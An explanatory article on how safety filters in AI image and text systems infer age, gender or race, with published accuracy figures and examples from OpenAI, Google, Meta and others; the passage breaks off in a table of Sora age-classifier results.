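# Demographic attribute classifiers in AI safety filters and whom they block

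## What a safety filter is and how it can infer who is shown

A demographic attribute classifier is a program that uses images, text or behavior to assign a person to a group, such as a gender, race or age band. A safety filter is a component outside an AI model that checks prompts, uploaded files and the model's output against a policy and can block whatever violates it. The two overlap when a filter's decision depends on who appears in a picture or whom a sentence is about. Some policies require this, such as a ban on sexual images of children, which a filter cannot enforce without judging age. In other cases, a filter learns from its training examples to respond to gender or ethnicity, although its builders never asked for this, and some people then get refusals that others do not.

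Most companies that sell access to closed models, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect, build in safety filters for input and output (François, Péran and colleagues, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Even a filter that wrongly stopped only one in a thousand would stop about 4 million a week.

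### One request, three checks

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself to ChatGPT and asks to see what she would have looked like in the 1980s, a prompt that OpenAI promoted in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Her request passes three checks, which the company describes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a system and what safeguards surround it.)

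The first check happens before the image model receives anything. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it finds a violation. In the previous version, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), safety classifiers did this job. These are smaller programs that sort text into categories. The check can infer something about the woman from her wording only if she uses phrases like "me as a teenager" or "my daughter and me."

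If the request goes through, a second, multimodal model examines the text and photograph the woman supplied. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and trained it to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt. The filter considers the photograph and instruction together because an innocent photograph and a bland instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit, such as undressing a classmate. The filter's input at this point includes a face and a body. If any input breaks the policy, generation stops.

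The image model then draws the picture, and the same safety reasoning model checks it before the woman sees it. The image model may have made her look younger than in the photograph or changed her clothes, so a harmless request can still end in a blocked picture.

OpenAI does not describe any step in this chain that outputs the woman's gender, race or age. But a large multimodal model can infer all three without such a step, and some policies make age relevant to its decision. For example, OpenAI reports that it runs several evaluation systems for high-risk categories involving minors. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether gender or race ever changes the verdict.

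Filter strictness also varies by product. According to OpenAI's developer reference, developers who build on its image models can leave moderation on "auto" or set it to "low" for less restrictive filtering, so the same portrait might be blocked in one app and allowed in another. The models also keep changing. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

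### From a score to a block

A classifier turns an input into a score and the score into a decision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one example, the company's free moderation model. A developer sends in text or an image, and the model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, such as "hate," "sexual" and "violence," along with one overall flag. The score measures how strongly the input resembles the violating examples in the training data. The threshold is the score above which the filter blocks. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks an image that scores 0.52 and allows one that scores 0.48, although the classifier rates them almost the same.

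In its guide *Moderation*, OpenAI advises developers to start with the overall flag as a first-pass decision and to use the scores for logging, routing and human review. Developers can also ignore the flag and choose their own threshold for the scores. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more material that the policy allows.

Three measures describe this trade-off. The table shows an invented filter that checks 10,000 images, of which 100 break the policy.

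| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted images | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of violating images that the filter blocks, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that it blocks, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of blocked images that are violating, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. A filter that wrongly blocks only 1% of permitted images can therefore still be wrong about more than half of what it blocks, because permitted images are so much more common. If violating and permitted images arrived in equal numbers, the same filter's precision would be about 99%.

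The false positive rate matters most to a person with a harmless picture, while recall matters most to a person whom someone else is trying to depict in an abusive image. Companies publish recall far more readily than false positive rates. For example, to test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, generated 3,112 images without applying its filters' verdicts, and had an automated grader judge each one ten times. The grader marked 685 as violating. The check on images would have caught 598 of these and the check on prompts 529. Together they would have caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27.

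Recall depends heavily on which images reach the filter. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, in which the model reasons before it draws, combined recall was only 87.5%. But undetected violations made up nearly the same share of all generated images, 0.8% against 0.9%, because the model more often responded to a bad request with a harmless picture, which left fewer violations for the filters to catch.

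This test does not provide a false positive rate. The grader judged 2,427 of the 3,112 images to be permitted, but OpenAI does not report how many of those the filters would have blocked. Even that figure would describe people trying to break the rules, not a woman who wants a 1980s portrait. Outsiders have trouble measuring the rate themselves. François and colleagues point out that researchers cannot compute average precision, a standard summary of a classifier's performance across thresholds, for services that do not return probability scores.

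Precision is published more often than recall because reviewers can measure it by checking only what the filter flagged. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company estimated that on user uploads it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would mean about the same recall and roughly double the precision. At fal, an early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. A lower threshold would normally bring in more doubtful cases.

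### Whose attributes, and who assigns them

"The person" in a filtering decision can be the person depicted in an upload or a generated picture, the person or group a text is about (such as the teenager in a story or the nationality in a joke), or the user who writes. In the 1980s portrait, the user and the person depicted are the same woman. If her brother uploads the photograph, he is the user and she is still the person depicted, so a filter that treats the face as the user's would misidentify the user.

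Filters also use different clues for the person shown or described than for the user. In an image, a filter can use skin, hair, clothing and body shape. A text may state a person's group or suggest it through a name. For users, the clues include dialect, spelling and habits of use, which some services use to estimate whether an account holder is under 18. An error about the person depicted typically blocks a single picture, while an error about the user can also affect that user's later requests.

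Any of these attributes can be self-reported, meaning the person states it, or perceived, meaning an observer assigns it. If a company pays annotators to label faces in photographs "man" or "woman," a classifier trained on those labels learns to predict the annotators' judgments. Its predictions may nearly always match theirs and still be wrong about a nonbinary person, or about a woman whom strangers usually take for a man. Race raises the same difficulty, and observers may also disagree with each other about it. To interpret any accuracy figure for gender or race, readers therefore need to know whether it was measured against self-reported or perceived attributes.

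Age is a little different because a date of birth settles it. But a photograph shows only apparent age, and a woman of 25 may look 16. A generated figure has no date of birth, only a perceived age, gender and race. When a rule against sexual images of minors is applied to generated figures, it has to be based on how old they look or on the age stated or implied in the prompt.

### Explicit and hidden inference

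Explicit inference is attribute inference that builders design into a filter and that appears in its output as a label or score. OpenAI's moderation model has a category called "sexual/minors," for sexual content that includes someone under 18. Applying that label correctly requires some inference about age, and a developer can read the result. The label covers only text, so the age is that of a person described in the text. An uploaded image can receive a score for "sexual" but not for "sexual/minors."

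OpenAI evaluates these categories with the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The scores were 0.872 for "sexual/minors" and 0.950 for "sexual." The gap may reflect the difficulty of judging age from words, but it could also arise if violating examples were rarer in the "sexual/minors" test data, because that lowers the score too.

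Hidden inference occurs when a filter's decision depends on an attribute it wasn't built to detect, or on a proxy for that attribute, such as a first name or a turn of phrase common in one community. For example, a filter might give the harmless sentence "My Latino neighbor borrowed a ladder" a higher violence score than "My tall neighbor borrowed a ladder." Ethnicity would then have influenced the score, but a developer would see only a slightly higher number, not a label for ethnicity.

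In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that its moderation models may have "counterfactual bias towards certain demographic attributes," because such bias is common in training data. "Counterfactual" refers to the test just described, which changes only the group and checks whether the score moves. To reduce this bias, the company generated sentences from templates like "[subject] is selfish." A sentence counted as hateful if the subject was a real group such as "Latino" and as safe if it was an object such as "black blanket." Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on the same precision-recall measure.

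That is a considerable gain in detecting hate, but OpenAI says only that the data reduced the bias "to some degree" and does not report the size of the gap between groups before or after. In the printed template, the group name always comes with an insult, and the safe version names no group. Such pairs can teach a model that the word "black" is harmless when it describes a blanket, but they contain no harmless sentence about Latinos, which a model would need in order to learn that mentioning a group is not an offense.

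### Results by policy, not by person

A developer can audit an explicit label by comparing it with the truth, but hidden inference shows up only when somebody compares results across groups of people. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 by sending adversarial prompts through the whole system. For Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The company breaks these figures down by nine policy areas, including hate, self-harm and political content, but not by the gender, race or age of the people shown.

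The gap matters most for sexual content. The filters blocked 89.1% of the time with sexual prompts but only 11.9% of the time with hateful prompts, because the image model itself usually produced something acceptable for the hateful ones. The filters therefore intervene most often where a judgment about a body or an age is most likely to affect the outcome, and the average miss rate for sexual prompts, 0.52%, could conceal unequal error rates between groups.

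This test could not show whether the filter's errors differ between women and men. The published percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which 0.52% would be one missed image, too few to compare the two groups. A useful comparison would need many more prompts, including permitted ones, because wrongful blocking can be measured only on requests that should have been allowed.

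OpenAI's (2026) model card for its CSAM classifier, for which the relevant attribute is age, includes a section on demographic performance. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call publishing any evaluation details "a rare move" in child safety. Until then, platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images.

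## Rules that make a filter infer age, gender or race

The case for building explicit inference into a filter fits in three lines:

1. The policy treats groups differently.
2. The filter must apply the policy.
3. Therefore, the filter must infer the group.

A filter has to infer a person's age, gender or race only if it has no other way to learn it. A bar can check passports instead of guessing ages from faces. A filter that receives a stranger's photograph usually can't do that, but it can sometimes block an image without estimating age. For example, OpenAI uses software from the child-safety organization Thorn to compare uploads with a database of known child sexual abuse images. A match is enough to block the file because the image was already known to show abuse.

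The premises can also be false. Some policies only sound as if they treat groups differently. A company can also have human reviewers enforce a rule, or replace it with a broader one that covers everyone.

### Age in Sora and ChatGPT

Age is the best example of an attribute that rules can require a filter to infer. OpenAI prohibited explicit sexual content on Sora, a video generator it released in December 2024 and has since closed, regardless of who appeared in it. The filter could therefore block an explicit video of a child without inferring the child's age. Age mattered more for what followed the block, such as a report to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and for material that would have been acceptable with adults in it.

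OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that predicted whether an image showed someone under 18 or a text referred to a minor. If a user uploaded a photograph of a child and asked Sora to animate it, the filter blocked the request, however innocent it was. If a user only described a child in words, Sora could make the video, but OpenAI applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. For example, with hypothetical violence thresholds of 0.5 for adults and 0.2 for children, a schoolyard scuffle that scored 0.4 might be blocked only because it involved children.

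The policy allowed cartoon and sketched children as long as the content was not sexual, so it depended on realism as well as age. But the classifier's only outputs were "is child" and "not child." In OpenAI's test, it labeled about three in ten fictional children as if they were real.

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and replaced the yes-or-no answer with three labels. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the new classifier, which the company based on Sora's, sorted every upload into "no photorealistic person," "photorealistic adult" or "photorealistic child." The first label gave drawings a place of their own. The rules changed too:

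| Request | Sora, December 2024 | 4o image generation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or edit a realistic picture of a child | Refused | Refused at launch |
| Create a realistic child from text alone | Allowed, with stricter thresholds | Allowed, within the other safety policies |
| Animate or edit a cartoon child | Allowed if not sexual | Outside the ban on editing realistic children |

A picture with both an adult and a child got the label "photorealistic child." A mother holding her baby therefore couldn't have the model change her hair color, even though the instruction concerned only her.

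OpenAI also tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child." In its test, the classifier recognized 97% of photorealistic children but only about 78% of adults. This caution makes sense because missing a child might let someone turn a real child's photograph into an abusive image, which is much worse than a wrongly flagged adult losing an edit.

But the filter keeps blocking the same adults. The 25-year-old woman who looks 16 would probably have one photograph after another refused, while most adults would rarely notice the rule. She would also have no way to correct the classifier if the system looked only at the picture. The written rule concerned children, but the filter also applied it to adults who might look like children. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter might flag younger-looking adults and said it would consider allowing edits of children's photographs later.

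### Google's adults-only setting

Google lets developers choose whether generated images can show people of all ages, only adults, or nobody, according to its *Vertex AI V1 API* reference, last updated in April 2026. If the developer doesn't choose a setting, the model determines whether an image includes people.

The "nobody" setting requires a filter only to detect a person or a face. "Adults only" also requires it to estimate age. Among Google's older Imagen models, the default was all ages for Imagen 4 and adults only for most other versions, according to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*.

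When a filter blocks something, the developer can receive a numeric code for the reason. In Google's list for Gemini image generation, 58061214 means that the filter detected a child in the prompt where the settings didn't allow one, and 17301594 means the same for the generated image. The code for a forbidden person or face is 39322892. Other codes cover categories such as celebrities, hate, sexual content and violence, but none covers gender or race.

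Google's video generator, Veo, rejects requests to depict children unless the developer has chosen "allow_all" and the project is on an allowlist. According to a reply in matstops's forum thread *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, Google's documentation permits only the adults-only setting for Veo 3 and 3.1 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. A family scene that an approved developer could make in Texas might therefore be unavailable in Spain.

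In the forum post *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer complained that Veo would not animate a grandfather and grandson on a forest path and returned code 17301594. The developer had selected "allow_all," and the starting image came from a Google model whose filters had passed it.

The filter correctly detected a child in the picture, though the post understandably calls blocking a family advertisement a false positive. If the project was not on the allowlist, the filter also applied Google's rule correctly. In that case, a more accurate age classifier would also have blocked the advertisement, so the developer's objection would be to the rule.

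### Nudity labels for women and men

The gender rule with the clearest effect on filters concerns nipples. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy bans photorealistic and digital images of visible female nipples, but not male ones, with exceptions for contexts such as breastfeeding and protest. The policy's bans on visible genitals and on the "stimulation of visible human nipples" don't distinguish by gender.

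Of these bans, only the one on female nipples makes a filter distinguish women from men. A detector may label male and female genitals separately, but a platform that bans both could merge the labels and block exactly the same pictures. To enforce the nipple ban, the filter has to rely on clues such as the shape of the chest, the hair or the face, because a man's chest and a woman's can look much alike in a close-up. It can infer only perceived gender this way, and may misjudge a trans man or a woman with a flat chest. The Sun Malaysia reported that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticized the policy's "binary view of gender" and asked for rules that don't discriminate by sex or gender.

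Detectors that developers can buy or download have the same distinction built in. NudeNet, a free nudity detector, draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label and a score. Its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, lists 18 labels, of which five are specifically female and three specifically male. NudeNet has a label for a covered female breast but none for a covered male one. It also labels faces as female or male. Enforcing a ban on nudity doesn't require the gender of a face, but a developer could use it to guess whether a chest in the picture is a man's or a woman's.

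Amazon's image-analysis service, Rekognition, goes further by putting female nipples in a more severe category than male ones. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists "Exposed Female Nipple" under the top-level category "Explicit" and "Exposed Male Nipple" under a milder one, for non-explicit nudity and kissing. A developer who blocks everything "Explicit" will therefore block a topless woman and allow a topless man, perhaps without having considered the difference. The previous version was even less transparent, because it labeled female nipples only as "Nudity."

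The moderation company Hive also distinguishes by gender. Its *Visual Moderation* guide puts female nipples in its general class for explicit content and shirtless men in its "suggestive" class. Hive says many customers don't use its more specific classes individually. Those customers may never see a label containing the word "female", but the distinction still affects what they block.

Some of Hive's narrower classes depend on who is wearing the garment. Its female swimwear class excludes men, "even if wearing revealing or feminine swimwear," so a bikini counts only if the classifier labels the wearer a woman. Its negligee class covers a person of any gender, and Hive could presumably have defined swimwear the same way. A platform that simply wants to keep swimwear off its pages does not need to infer the wearer's gender.

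### Insults that depend on their target

In text, the relevant group is often the one under attack, and the sentence may name it. To handle "Norwegians are stupid," a filter has to recognize that "Norwegians" refers to a nationality and that the insult applies to them. This is still attribute inference, but it is much easier than guessing a stranger's nationality or ethnicity from a face or a dialect. Slurs, nicknames and coded phrases make it harder.

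To apply its rules, OpenAI's moderation model must judge which group a text attacks. The model's "hate" category covers attacks based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Changing one noun in an abusive sentence can therefore move it from one category to the other.

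A developer who blocks both categories at comparable thresholds doesn't need to distinguish between them, but one who allows rude remarks about chess players and not about Norwegians does. Even then, the filter only needs to detect that the target is a protected group, not which one, because the rule treats attacks on white people and Black people the same way. Both categories accept only text, so an insulting picture doesn't receive a hate score.

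Rules of this kind can still produce odd results. Fortune (2017) described a slide that Facebook used to train content reviewers, which asked which group the company protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The correct answer was white men. Race and sex were both protected categories, so a group defined by the two together was also protected. Facebook treated the other two groups as unprotected subsets because driving and age were not on its list. The rule protected white men and not black children because of how it combined categories, although it didn't favor any race by name.

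### Facebook's 2020 change

By 2020 Facebook was also removing hate speech automatically, and some of its researchers wanted the software to consider which group a post attacked. Their project, WoW ("worst of the worst"), scored types of attack by how harmful people perceived them to be. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that the systems would put a higher priority on removing "Gay people are disgusting" than "Men are pigs."

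Facebook made a smaller change than the headline suggests. According to The Washington Post, the researchers had proposed limiting automatic removal to hate against five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race. Direct threats of violence against anyone would still have come down. Executives rejected this in February 2020. They instead approved a narrower step, to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. This raised the priority of anti-Black slurs mainly by lowering that of other attacks. Dwoskin and colleagues put the effect at roughly 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

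Facebook's written policy still treated all races alike and classed these comments as hate speech. A spokeswoman told Courthouse News that the company would remove them if users reported them. The filter had previously only needed to recognize an attack on a protected group, but now it had to identify the group, which reverses the usual argument for explicit inference.

The researchers had considerable evidence that the old system targeted the wrong content. According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men. Of the content users reported as most harmful, 55% attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people. Facebook also asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts. Five of the ten they judged worst attacked Black people, and white conservatives whom the researchers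 visited in Southern states largely agreed.

The 90% figure doesn't prove that the classifier made more mistakes about one group than another, because even an evenhanded filter will delete "men are pigs" very often if the remark is very common. The better evidence is The Washington Post's report that the software consistently failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts. Giving less priority to insults against men doesn't fix one cause of those failures. Facebook had barred the software from automatically deleting many slurs because it was hard to detect when members of a community were using them in a friendly way.

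Free speech was another argument for the change. People who describe racism often have to mention white people, and Facebook's filters frequently deleted such posts. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 followers, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white." Fewer automatic deletions could give users like her more freedom to talk about discrimination, even if some real insults stayed up longer.

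The obvious objection is that people deserve the same protection whatever their race or sex. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, is titled *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy*. Facebook executives had a more practical worry about the five-group plan, which would have ended the automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone later defended the plan's rejection on similar grounds. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that Facebook had already put its "thumb on the scale" by using an algorithm that disproportionately protected white users.

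The survey supports a ranking by severity better than a ranking by race. Users rated real posts, which differed in wording, violence and target, and one of the ten rated worst was a violent comment about white people. To isolate the effect of the target, Facebook would have had to show users the same insult with only the group changed. A filter that ranked dehumanizing language and threats above ordinary contempt might have achieved much of what the researchers wanted without a list of favored groups. But people who believe identical words do more harm to those who already face more discrimination would still have a real reason to make the filter identify the target.

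Outsiders could not check how the change worked out. Facebook didn't publish the accuracy of its hate speech algorithms. Laura Murphy, who led an independent civil rights audit of the company, said Facebook had told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted, but the internal documents contained several breakdowns by targeted group.

### The race of a person in a picture

None of the public documents described above from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Hive, NudeNet or Meta shows a production filter that blocks a picture because of the inferred race of the person in it. But these documents cover only a few companies and products, and a company may use internal labels that it doesn't publish.

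This is unsurprising, though, because these content policies don't forbid pictures of people of a particular race, so the argument's first premise is false. Rules against hateful images come closer to requiring a filter to infer race. One post in Facebook's survey showed a chimpanzee with a caption that identified it as Michelle Obama. To detect the racism, a filter has to connect the picture with a Black woman, but it can do so from her name, without classifying a face.

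Facebook's ban on blackface is a more difficult case because it seems to require a judgment about the wearer's race. The offense depends on a person who isn't Black being made up to look Black. A filter could instead look for signs of the makeup, such as an unnatural boundary at the neck or exaggerated painted lips. If it relied on dark skin as a proxy, it might block Black people's own photographs. In its public comments on the ban, Facebook doesn't explain whether or how its software detects blackface.

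Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the absence of race labels. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation for bias, it sorted the people in generated pictures by gender, skin tone and seven racial groups to measure how varied the pictures were. It reported these categories only as part of those tests, not as grounds for blocking.

Race can still affect whom a filter blocks by skewing its age estimates. In its Sora system card, OpenAI acknowledged that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups. A filter with that flaw would more often mistake adults from those groups for children and block them.

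## How accurately images reveal gender, race and age

A face classifier's measured accuracy depends on whether researchers compare its output with observers' guesses about the people in the photographs or with the facts about them. A classifier that usually matches the guesses can still do badly against the facts.

### Whose answer counts as correct

Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used the face classifier FairFace to check how diverse two sets of face images were. They put the accuracy of its gender labels at about 97% for men and 95% for women. But they counted a label as correct if it matched the majority vote of three annotators, who could choose only "man" or "woman."

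Software had generated 10,000 of the about 11,500 faces, so for those the annotators' perception was the only possible standard. With photographs of real people, checking a program against annotators' labels can hide errors completely. If 20 of the 1,000 people in a test are nonbinary, a program with only two gender labels gets all 20 wrong, but it can still score 100% if the annotators used the same two labels. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not adequately represent transgender people. A platform with a rule about female nipples could therefore measure 97% accuracy and still not know how often its filter misjudges trans users.

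Age estimates can be judged against a person's true age or the age observers perceive. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tests one model against both, using the same photographs. The model's estimates differed from the true ages by 4.75 years on average and from the perceived ages by 4.22 years. It had learned, at least in part, to estimate apparent age. If such a model estimates that a 25-year-old woman who looks 16 is 16, its estimate is nine years below her true age but matches her perceived age.

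### Gender Shades and the withdrawn labels

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of gender classifiers. It evaluated three commercial systems on photographs of members of parliament, grouped by gender and skin type. The systems mislabeled the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

All three systems had high error rates for darker-skinned women, at 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, MIT News reported. For women with the darkest of six skin types, two of the systems were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, hardly better than random guessing.

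Earlier test sets would have made such failures easy to miss. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Buolamwini (2017) found that only 4.4% of the faces in a government face recognition benchmark belonged to darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified 34.7% of those women would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini built a new benchmark in which 47% of the faces had darker skin, and recommended that developers report accuracy separately for darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned men.

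Google withdrew gender labels from its image-analysis service in 2020, and Microsoft did the same in 2022. Developers could still get gendered labels elsewhere, including from Amazon, Hive and NudeNet. Withdrawing a gender label also doesn't stop a model from using the same visual clues to make other classifications.

Gender classifiers have probably improved since 2018, but the 95% accuracy for women in Lafargue and colleagues' audit doesn't prove that the old gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women has closed. If one woman in ten had darker skin and the program misclassified a third of those women, it could still reach 95% for women overall by classifying about 98% of the others correctly.

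It is also unclear how far these results apply to nudity detectors. Buolamwini and Gebru tested pictures of faces, but a nudity detector may have to classify a picture of a chest with no face visible. The error rate on such pictures could be higher or lower, so a developer would have to measure it separately.

### Race and skin type

Race is harder to score because there is no agreed list of categories. OpenAI used seven when it tested the variety of people in 4o's pictures: white, Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. Many academic datasets use only Latino, Asian, white, Black and "other," a list that Lafargue and colleagues trace to the 2000 US census. An Indian woman and a Japanese woman would probably both count as Asian on this shorter list, but they belong to different groups on OpenAI's.

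Using fewer race categories can raise a classifier's score without improving the classifier. If a program often confuses Japanese and Vietnamese faces, merging the two groups into "Asian" turns those mistakes into correct answers. A figure like "90% accurate on race" therefore means little without the list of categories. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of bias in generated faces, checks FairFace's race labels against the same photographs twice, once with five categories and once with four.

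The categories also don't correspond neatly to anything a camera records. OpenAI evaluated its CSAM classifier by estimated race. Rodriguez and colleagues write of this evaluation that US racial categories do not measure biological phenotype, meaning a person's physical traits.

Some researchers record skin type instead of race. Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatology scale with six types defined largely by how skin reacts to the sun. A photograph doesn't show how easily someone burns, so annotators have to guess from appearance. Lafargue and colleagues merged types III and IV because their three annotators so rarely agreed on them.

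Software can instead calculate skin tone from the pixels. One common measure is the individual typology angle, or ITA:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin in the picture, from 0 to 100, and b* is the position of the skin's color on a scale from blue to yellow. Lighter skin normally gives a larger angle. For example, with L* at 70 and b* at 15, the angle is about 53 degrees. If dimmer light reduced L* to 55 and left b* unchanged, the angle for the same person would fall to about 18 degrees.

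Even in good light, one skin-color angle can match several Fitzpatrick types, so Lafargue and colleagues combined the color measurements with a neural network that analyzed the whole face. In their audit, they assumed its labels for type V, the second darkest, were right 93% of the time for faces it classified as men and 85% for faces it classified as women. The difference could affect any audit that uses such labels to compare darker-skinned women with darker-skinned men.

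Buolamwini's thesis calls skin type an imprecise proxy for ethnicity and shows type IV skin in people from four regions of the world. A filter that treated dark skin as a sign of one ethnic group would therefore make many mistakes even if it measured skin type perfectly.

### Age estimates by sex and region of birth

The most useful public measurements of age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that developers submit voluntarily. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first round, which tested six algorithms on about 11.5 million government photographs, including visa pictures, mug shots and webcam images from border crossings. The tests compared the software's estimates with people's actual ages, so the results measure accuracy rather than just agreement with human guesses.

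NIST mainly measured the accuracy of age estimates by mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. On visa photographs, this error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. As in 2014, it was almost always higher for women than for men, and NIST doesn't know why. No algorithm was the most accurate for every group, and one that did well on some groups could do poorly on others.

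NIST (2026) also compares people born in six regions: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and South Asia. It uses birthplace because this is often a strong indicator of ethnicity, but the two don't always match. A woman born in London to Nigerian parents would not count as West African in this test, although her face would resemble those of women who do.

The best age estimation algorithms now do fairly well on several groups that earlier face software often handled badly. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest error for South Asian women, at 2.5 years, and for West African women, at 2.9, among those submitted to NIST's benchmark, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Its error for West African men was 2.5 years. Three months later, the company Innovatrics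 reduced its error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

These figures show what is possible rather than how a typical product performs, because a filter usually has to use one algorithm for all groups, and the best algorithm for one group may not be the best for another. NIST's pictures are also easier to classify than many uploads because each shows a single face, often from the front and against a plain background.

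*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) provides a more realistic test set, with partly visible bodies, statues and cartoons as well as clear faces. Laws that protect children generally apply whether or not a picture shows a face, but a program that estimates age only from faces cannot assess a child who has turned away from the camera.

General-purpose models could use clothing, posture and setting as well. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tests how well large models that handle both images and text estimate a person's age without special training. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4o could do this but had some difficulty with the youngest and oldest people. GPT-4o is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about the models that check images now.

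### How a small bias becomes a block

An average error of three years can put an age estimate on the wrong side of 18 and change a filter's verdict. Suppose a filter labels everyone it estimates to be under 18 a child. For one group, its estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with an average error of 3.1 years. For a second group, the estimates are spread just as widely but are two years too low on average.

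| True age | Labeled "child," first group | Labeled "child," second group |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 78% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The average error for the second group is about 3.5 years, only 0.4 years more than for the first. Yet the filter mistakes the second group's 25-year-olds for children nearly three times as often. A filter could therefore treat two groups very differently even if their average errors are almost equal.

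The same bias helps 17-year-olds in the second group, because the filter correctly classifies more of them as minors. If a program overestimated a group's ages, adults in that group would have fewer pictures blocked and teenagers in it would get less protection.

An average over all ages can also hide bias in both directions. On one set of faces, the model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* had almost no overall bias, but it overestimated the youngest people's ages by 3.3 years and underestimated the oldest people's by 4.8. Young children were the easiest to judge, with an average error of 0.75 years up to age five, because their faces are distinctive and change quickly. A filter should rarely mistake a toddler for an adult, and most of its difficult cases will be people in their late teens and twenties.

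FairFace's mistakes follow a similar pattern. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* finds that FairFace chose the right age group for about 86% of a set of adult faces, and that most errors put people in a neighboring group. Confusing a woman of 38 with one of 42 doesn't affect a filter for children, but an error of the same size between 16 and 20 changes the filter's result.

One remedy is to raise the cutoff. Under "Challenge 25," a rule some shops use for alcohol, staff ask anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove that they are at least 18. NIST also tests algorithms this way, and in May 2026 the lowest rate of minors passing was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update. NIST counts a minor who passes as old enough as a false positive, but for a filter that blocks pictures of children, a false positive is an adult flagged as a child.

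The burden falls on young adults. With a cutoff of 25, the filter in the example above would flag half of all 25-year-olds and about 90% of 20-year-olds, even in the group whose ages it estimates without bias. In a shop, they could prove their age with a driver's license.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI published enough detail about two of its age classifiers to calculate how often they mistook adults for children. For Sora, OpenAI reported these counts:

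| Images tested | Number | Labeled "child" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

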